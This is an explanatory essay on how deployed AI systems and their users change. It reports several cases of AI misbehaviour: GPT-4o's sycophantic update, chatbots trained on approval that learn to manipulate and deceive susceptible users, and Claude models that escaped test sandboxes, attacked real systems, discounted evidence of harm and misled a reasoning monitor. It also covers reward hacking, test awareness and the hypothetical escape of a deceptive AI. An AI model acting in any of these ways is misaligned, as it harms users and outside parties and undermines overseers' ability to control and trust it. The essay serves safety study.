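A recommender's data can also change because the system has detected an interest that users already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to discourage late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. In a randomized experiment, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

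Luo and colleagues propose that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign produced the missing clicks, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity content. If this explanation is right, users' tastes need not have changed. The campaign came from outside the recommender, but the lasting rise in use was self-induced, because it would have ended with the campaign if the recommender had not changed its policy.

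### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

Clicks on recommended articles can't separate these explanations, because the recommender determines which articles people can click. A company could reserve a few places on the page for randomly chosen articles and assign users to different recommenders for several months. An election would lead every group to click more of the random articles about politics. If one recommender were changing tastes, its users would come to click on different random articles from everyone else. Clicks on the random articles would stay similar across groups if the recommender had only learned its users' existing tastes, even as the rest of the page changed.

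To find out whether training rewards changing users' tastes, the company would have to vary the training. It could select one recommender on immediate clicks and another on clicks over the following month, then compare how far the tastes of each one's users moved when the two recommenders were similarly accurate. Developers who have never used PBT may still need this test, because trying out many versions of a recommender and keeping the ones whose users click most after a month is much the same as doing PBT by hand.

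Retraining on recent clicks is a sensible response to a shift caused by an election. But if the recommender itself has narrowed its readers' interests, retraining fits it more closely to those narrower interests and may narrow them further. A path-specific objective or a shorter horizon can remove an incentive to narrow them, though some drift may continue without that incentive, as Farquhar and colleagues found. The company would then have to change what it shows, for example by setting aside more space for unfamiliar subjects.

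Remedies for self-induced change can do harm when the world has changed. If a recommender were penalized for any departure from readers' original interests, it would be penalized for covering a war that everyone now wants to read about. Comparing its readers with current readers who get random recommendations avoids this, because both groups hear about the war. To make that comparison, the company must either keep giving some users a worse feed or trust a simulator trained on readers from before the war.

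## A chatbot whose behaviour and users both change

A company that runs a chatbot updates the model every few months, while its users start asking new things. If the answers get worse, either change could be the cause. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

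### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

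Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. If so, much of the harm came from an interaction between the changes, and testing them one at a time would have missed it. The bank's extra defaults were similar, since they appeared only with both the new model and the downturn.

OpenAI tested the combined model offline on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no test before launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response.

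An A/B test compares both versions over the same period, so the weakness here was in OpenAI's metrics. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and it had just trained the new model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A high score was therefore no longer good evidence of quality, as with an overoptimized reward model.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

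The timing is strong evidence that the update caused the flattery, since hundreds of millions of people are unlikely to have changed their habits over one weekend. There is weaker evidence about which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs-up signal, the natural way to isolate its effect.

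### What training on approval can do

An earlier experiment tested such a signal by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to play the users and to rate the chatbot's answers. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained it to give more answers like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones, and then they collected new conversations. They used four kinds of situation in which approval is a poor guide:

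| Situation | Why approval misleads | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | The user can't see that the booking failed | To claim success or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | The user gives better ratings after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | The user likes agreement | To agree with extreme views |

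The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the third situation, the chatbot received more reward by changing what the user did, which is the kind of incentive discussed for news recommenders.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else proper advice. It recognized them from details of their background, even when those details did not describe them as gullible. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model scored the same as the original.

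An A/B test could also miss such targeting. In a trial with 10,000 users, the targeted 2% would be 200 people, and they would rate the new model higher than the old one.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, however, the model trained this way tried to talk the user out of the trip instead of lying about the booking.

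The experiment had no real users and trained the chatbot mainly on approval, whereas OpenAI combined approval with other signals. The experiment shows that approval can teach a chatbot to flatter and manipulate, but not how much the thumbs-up signal contributed in April 2025.

### Rollback as a counterfactual comparison

After a rollback, today's users talk to the old model. Suppose graders find undeserved praise in 4% of conversations in March, 12% after an update, and 6% once the company restores the old model. By the counterfactual test, the update caused 6 of the 8 additional percentage points. The other 2 remain under the old model, so they must come from something else, most likely the users.

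The rollback can't show why the users changed. They may have started asking for opinions on their poems for reasons of their own, or because the flattering version had made asking enjoyable. In the second case, the remaining 2 points are also self-induced. Switching off X's algorithm had the same limitation.

To find out whether the update changed its users, the company would have to keep a random group of them on the old model throughout. If that group stays at 4% while the others reach 6%, the update changed the others. If it also reaches 6%, users would have changed without the update.

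GPT-4o's flattering version was in use for only a few days, so it probably had little lasting effect on most people's habits. Conversations that continue across the rollback are a more immediate complication. Someone who returns on Tuesday to a chat from Saturday gives the restored model a transcript full of the flattering version's praise, which may influence its next answer. A clean comparison would use only conversations that began after the rollback.

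Users had also changed over a longer period. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Praising a plan to stop taking medication could do much more damage than praising a weak essay. The harm from the update therefore depended partly on this change in use, which the rollback did not reverse.

### The same prompts for different models

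A company can also separate the two causes without experimenting on its users by varying one at a time, as in the reward-model tests. For example, it can give the same stored prompts to the old model and the new one.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

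A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question by chance, so Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. On an opinion survey, two runs of GPT-3.5's March version gave different answers to 2.8% of questions, and two runs of its June version differed on 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

#### Ability or format

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the paper, objected that a change in behavior is not a loss of ability. In June, GPT-4 put its programs inside formatting marks that display code neatly in a chat window but stop the program from running. Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text and found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% to 70% by June. GPT-4 had improved at programming but become worse at following the instruction to write only code.

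Critics objected that the first version of the prime-number test used only primes. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so both seemed to be guessing.

The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a later version with 500 primes and 500 non-primes. This version does not fully answer the objection, because Chen and colleagues, unlike the critics, did not exclude numbers with small factors. About two-thirds of the non-primes in their range, 1,000 to 20,000, end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "prime" unless the last digit ruled it out would score about 84%. The March GPT-4's score is therefore not evidence that it did more than this, although it may have.

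The fall from 52% to 10% was a real failure for a business that fed GPT-4's code straight into other software, regardless of the model's ability. But the business could fix this by stripping out the formatting marks, which is much easier than finding a better model.

Outside developers may not know that a model has changed, because a provider can update it without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed by the second test.

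### The same model for prompts from different dates

The matching check is to run one frozen model on prompts from different dates. If it misbehaves more often on the recent ones, the prompts have changed. Few people outside AI companies have the dated prompts this requires, but researchers have measured how use of ChatGPT changed.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages by topic and purpose. They found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%, although the number of work messages also rose. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages.

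New users alone could have produced a shift of this size. Suppose total messages grew sixfold, existing users sent as many as before, and 53% of their messages were still unrelated to work. If 77% of new users' messages were unrelated to work, the overall share would reach 73%.

To find out whether existing users had changed, the researchers grouped people by when they joined and followed each group over time. The shift occurred among both existing and new users, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025). *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) adds that later groups sent slightly more non-work messages than earlier ones. Newcomers therefore contributed a little to the shift, but existing users also changed their habits.

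Some of the apparent change in habits may come from which accounts the study covers. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* notes that the study includes only consumer plans, so an employee who moved work questions to a company account would appear to have stopped using ChatGPT for work.

Later research also finds changes within individual users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports that expressive use grew to about a fifth of conversations in every country. But trends differ between products. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), Bing Copilot users' conversations grew to about 1.5 times as many messages, while those in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models, became slightly shorter.

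None of these studies establishes why people's habits changed. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before May 2025, and people may have asked it more personal questions because it had become better at answering them. Tracking users by the date they joined separates newcomers from existing users, but it doesn't show whether the change was self-induced or exogenous, because every group used the updated models.

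### Why stored prompts mislead in long conversations

A stored opening question is a fair test for any model, but by the user's fifth message, the user is responding to four answers from the old model. Suppose someone asks whether to quit a job, the old model mentions rent, and the user's next message is about savings. A flattering new model might have called the plan brave, and the user might then have asked for help with a resignation letter. The stored conversation doesn't include that request, so the new model isn't tested on it.

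Like the car that copies an expert's recorded driving, the new model may make its worst mistakes in situations it creates itself, which the transcripts don't contain. Replaying the transcripts can therefore make the model look safer than it is, or more dangerous if it would have kept the conversation out of trouble.

Developers can use another language model to simulate the user and respond to the new answers, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues did. The result depends on how realistic the simulated user is.

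### Testing new models on past traffic

OpenAI now replays real conversations on a large scale before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, described the method in June 2026. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the rate of each kind is used to forecast its rate after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

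OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. Among kinds of banned content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that previously provoked bad answers, got 7 right.

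A much simpler forecast, that the rates would not change, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but no better on average. The researchers emphasize that replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors replay because it includes only cases where a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows in advance which cases those will be.

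The researchers also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release, when they had improved the method but had not yet looked at the outcomes.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

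#### Separating changed conversations from faulty replay

To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, GPT-5.2's and its own. This is the frozen-model check, so any difference between the two results comes from the conversations. To isolate flaws in the replay software, they also took GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared its replayed answers with its live ones.

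The software caused most of the largest errors. With perfect software, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Over the few months between these models, changes in conversations therefore caused less error than imperfect simulation did. But those conversations include earlier answers from whichever model took part, so the comparison mixes changes in users with the effects of those answers. Comparing only the opening messages would remove those effects, but not any habits that users had formed in earlier conversations.

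Misbehavior rates also changed while a model was in use, and for the typical kind of misbehavior, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Part of it may come from updates to the system prompt rather than changes in users. A developer who sees a modest rise after a release therefore can't assume that the new model caused it.

The method regenerates only one answer per conversation, so it could miss harms that build up over many messages. The forecast rate of encouraging emotional dependence was 10.6 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 32.1. If dependence develops gradually, the method would be expected to underestimate it, but flaws in the software could also explain the gap. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

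#### Older conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 for WildChat, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. For six kinds of misbehavior connected with longer tasks and tools, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains few such tasks, and its volunteers may differ from ordinary ChatGPT users, so the age of the conversations is only one possible reason for the errors.

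Replay of this kind would have tested the April 2025 update on realistic questions before its release, but someone would still have had to check for flattery. The 20 kinds of misbehavior include emotional dependence and the reinforcement of delusions, but not ordinary flattery. OpenAI also runs an automated search for unexpected problems, which would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, though this is only one case and the fault was fairly common.

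### Choosing a remedy

When an update introduces a fault, developers can fix it quickly by restoring the old model. This works less well when people have begun to ask for something new, because developers tested the old model on even older questions. In that case, they need recent prompts and tests for the new use. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat personal advice as a more important part of its safety work.

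OpenAI also planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This could discourage flattery that people later regret. But, as with a news recommender, a longer horizon can also reward the chatbot for changing what satisfies its users.

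## Whether misbehaviour that begins after deployment is a distribution shift

The flattering version of GPT-4o misbehaved from its first day in use. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also worry about systems that behave well throughout training and do harm only later, when they have new opportunities. Researchers disagree about whether to call this a failure under distribution shift, and the answer affects which remedies make sense.

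### The argument over the label

Researchers who call misbehaviour after deployment a distribution shift argue by elimination. A model that does harm in use may have done much the same in training without its developers recognising the harm. If it didn't, the behaviour is new, most likely because the model has encountered situations too different from the ones it was trained on.

AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts that a distribution shift may well come before a catastrophe, but he thinks the shift explains little. The claim is nearly true by definition, since the system caused no catastrophes in training. The real world is also always shifting, so the label doesn't distinguish the dangerous cases. Ngo compares AI with humans, who evolved the skills and goals that threaten other species before they changed their surroundings. He locates the danger in how people think, which led to those changes.

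Defenders of the label "distribution shift" answer that it would have been useful to an overseer of human evolution, who could have checked in advance how humans would treat animals elsewhere or kept humans where they were. Ngo also imagines a model that stays in one environment but grows more intelligent during training, until it realizes that it could turn on its developers. The defenders reply that the model's earlier good behavior never guaranteed that it would behave well once it became more capable.

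David Krueger, who worked on the tests for auto-induced shift, objects to the label for another reason. Krueger describes an AI that knows how to appear well-behaved and does so during training while covertly pursuing its own goal. Another researcher replied that such an AI still needs a shift, from a situation in which it can't escape its developers' control to one in which it can. But Krueger has in mind an AI that escapes during training. For that to happen, the AI only has to become more capable and perhaps covertly influence its surroundings. Once it acts on its plan, the distribution does shift, but the AI caused the shift, and the developers never decided to deploy it.

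This dispute is partly about words. If a distribution shift is a change in the data a model receives, then a model that grows more capable while its inputs stay the same has changed its policy without encountering a shift. If the model then changes its surroundings, the resulting shift is self-induced, whereas a shift that occurs because its developers connect it to new systems on a date they had already set is exogenous.

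Release after a safety evaluation is harder to classify. A model that failed the evaluation would have stayed in the laboratory, so by the counterfactual test, passing it helped to cause the shift. This applies both to a harmless model and to one that behaves well in order to be released. To tell them apart, developers would need to know whether release serves one of the model's own aims, just as they need to know whether a news recommender gains by changing its readers.

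### Poor skills and wrong goals

A policy can fail in two different ways when its inputs fall outside its training distribution. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) call it capability misgeneralization when the policy acts incompetently, and goal misgeneralization when it acts competently but toward a goal its developers did not intend.

They illustrate the wrong-goal case with an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and used up one key per box. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agent still competently collected more keys than it could use.

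The distinction matters because a remedy for poor skills can make a wrong goal more dangerous. Suppose an agent plans by predicting the results of its actions with one model and scoring those results with another. Better predictions will make it more competent in new situations. But if the scoring model is biased, the agent will also get better at reaching the wrong results, as Ngo and colleagues point out.

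A 2026 research agenda on caution in AI systems starts from the distribution-shift view and defines alignment by behavior, since no one can observe a system's true goal directly. Under this definition, an AI that acts as intended under supervision is aligned in that situation, and the question is whether it will keep behaving well when supervision stops. This approach has the advantage of being testable. The agenda acknowledges that trying to be safe and failing differs from not trying, and it offers its definition to complement talk of goals. It also excludes some failures, such as harm from several AI agents that would each be safe alone.

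### What broader training and detectors can do

Developers can try to prevent surprises by training on more kinds of situation. *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends this as one measure among several, but concedes that it doesn't directly address mesa-optimization, in which a trained system itself pursues an objective, possibly not the intended one. The research agenda adds that training can't cover everything, partly because the world keeps producing situations that didn't exist during training. It gives the example of a coffee-making robot trained only on clear worktops. When a vase is in the way, the training data don't show whether breaking it is good, bad or irrelevant.

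The agenda therefore proposes that an AI should detect when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and then ask for help or do something safe. Researchers on one of its projects tried this in two video games built to produce goal misgeneralization. In one game, CoinRun, the aim is to get a coin, but during training the coin is always at the right-hand wall, so an agent can't tell whether it should go to the coin or to the wall. When the coin was somewhere else, sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar input failed to identify the change. It worked better to have the agent simply ask for help if it had worked on a level for a while without solving it.

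A plausible reason is that nothing on the screen looked new; only the positions of the coin and the wall relative to each other had changed. The simple rule responds to lack of progress instead of appearance, so it can catch an agent that is stuck because it has the wrong goal, but not one whose wrong goal lets it finish the level.

Other projects in the agenda study what happens after the alarm. Researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can ask a mentor will eventually perform about as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. In experiments with language-model agents, they told each agent it could quit and should do so if it couldn't rule out harm. Safety rose by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

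These methods suit an AI that meets a situation nobody foresaw. An AI that is waiting for a chance to misbehave doesn't need a detector, because it already knows that the situation has changed. Ngo and colleagues warn that a policy that knows enough about its own circumstances could use detectable shifts to recognize whether it is in training, and misbehave only where it expects no penalty. The agenda acknowledges that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. It presents its methods as part of training an agent to cooperate, not as a way to catch one that doesn't.

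### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, covers four incidents that bear on both sides of the dispute. In these incidents, Anthropic's Claude models got into real organizations' systems during exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

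In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model also entered a real company's database. It mostly described the internet as a simulation while doing this.

#### Who caused the shift

People caused the initial change, and the connection would have been open whatever the models did, so the change was exogenous. The models' later encounters with real companies were self-induced, because a model that stayed within the fictional network would not have encountered them.

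Two of the models started looking elsewhere after losing their targets. A monitoring chart would have shown the same thing in both cases, but the causes differed. In one run, the exercise's software shut the target down after 24 hours. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It then tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work.

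The misconfiguration also produced something like a concept shift. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, where reckless actions affect no one outside. Anthropic suggests this may have biased its models toward assuming a simulation when uncertain. Once the connection was open, the same kind of action could harm real people, although the instructions still described a simulation.

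#### Whether the models could tell

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, the company thought this explanation was too generous, because Mythos 5 had discounted strong evidence. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of output from the run by itself, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly identified such evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

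That gap is not conclusive, because the copies saw each piece without the rest of the run. A model that has just read that it has no internet access has some reason to doubt contrary signs. The researchers got stronger evidence by editing the record and letting the model continue from there. When they made the output more realistic just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

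When told plainly that the system was on the public internet, the model did not publish the software by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its behavior therefore depended partly on what it believed, but a serious possibility of harming real people was not enough to deter it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In replications of that test, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed.

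Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company it had found as real but treated it as part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate of further contact from about 69% to 23%. A detector that signalled only that the model had left the simulation would have given it no new information.

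The models' own activity also weakened the effect of their instructions. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the exercise, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time if three of its own turns came between the reminder and that action. As in the running-total experiment, the model was reading a history it had partly written.

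These results support Ngo's point that the reasoning matters more than the label. But the models could not have done the harm without the open connection, and Anthropic admits that it had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its limits. The defenders of the distribution-shift view are right that such a test was missing.

#### The cells that researchers observed

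To separate the model's contribution from the environment's, one would compare different models on both a simulated and a real internet. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay out of bounds, and measured how often each model did something severely harmful:

| Model | Simulated internet | Real internet |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% of runs | Harm observed, no comparable rate |
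| Opus 5 (newer) | 31% | Not observed |
| Mythos 5.1 (newer) | 33% | Not observed |

The left-hand column shows that changing the model changes the result when the environment stays the same. It can't show what the newer models would do on the real internet. In every harmful run, the model correctly believed that something in the setting was fake.

Replaying the original incidents only partly fills the gap. When Opus 5 took over from Mythos 5 at the decisive moment, it declined to proceed every time. Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time at the same point, compared with 23% for Mythos 5 itself. But Opus 5 almost never declined at the corresponding moment in another model's run. As with stored chatbot conversations, each replacement model was continuing a history that a different model had produced, and might never have reached that position by itself.

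AISI's incident adds a comparison between models that were deliberately given access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* gives a total of 10 such runs out of 122 across several models. If the 43 runs are among the 122, the other models took such actions in 1 of 79 runs, or about 1%, compared with 21% for Mythos 5. The environment was the same and the gap is too large to be likely by chance, so it probably comes from differences between the models. Those differences could be in skill as well as restraint, because a less capable model may never get far enough to do harm.

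This 21% and the 82% in the table come from different tasks, and the simulated exercise used an automated tester that actively tried to provoke bad behavior. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that a real internet makes Mythos 5 more careful.

#### Better training or better recognition of tests

The newer models' lower rate of misbehaviour in simulation may mean that they have become more careful, or that they have become better at recognizing a test and behaving well in it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

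Anthropic has a fairly clean comparison of the effects of training. Its researchers took one version of the model from midway through training and continued training it in two ways. The version that became Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 out of 10 for biased reasoning, where 1 is best. The version given more alignment exercises scored 2.8. But these measurements also came from simulations, so the researchers can't rule out that the second version scored better because it was better at recognising tests.

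OpenAI notes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the awareness changed the models' behavior, or in which direction. A model that thinks it is in a test may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

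Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in a recognizable simulation is harder to interpret. Developers could learn more from it by varying how realistic the simulation is and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Remedies for the environment and for the model

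Anthropic believes that isolating the tests properly would have prevented all four of its incidents. AISI (2026) also holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Isolation works regardless of the model's aims, provided the model can't get around it. But it doesn't control what the model does in ordinary use, where the model may need internet access to be useful.

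Giving the model a way to stop also helps. When the researchers told the model whose target had shut down that it could end a faulty task without penalty, it ended the task every time, within four turns of losing the target. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 unsuccessful actions before it turned to a real company, so the simple rule from the video games, to ask for help after a long time without progress, would probably have triggered in time.

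Monitoring the model's reasoning was less dependable. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation also convinced the monitor. When the reasoning was hidden from it, the monitor flagged about half. But hiding the reasoning doesn't always help. In another incident, the monitor noticed the harm only because the model's reasoning mentioned it.

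The alignment exercises used in training broaden the range of situations the model encounters, but they also change which behavior is rewarded. In some of them the task is impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 with the opposite incentive, in environments that encouraged it to exploit flaws in its scoring. That version carried out a simulated attack on another company in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models ever did. Adding unfamiliar situations to that version's training would not have corrected it if cheating in them still earned a reward.
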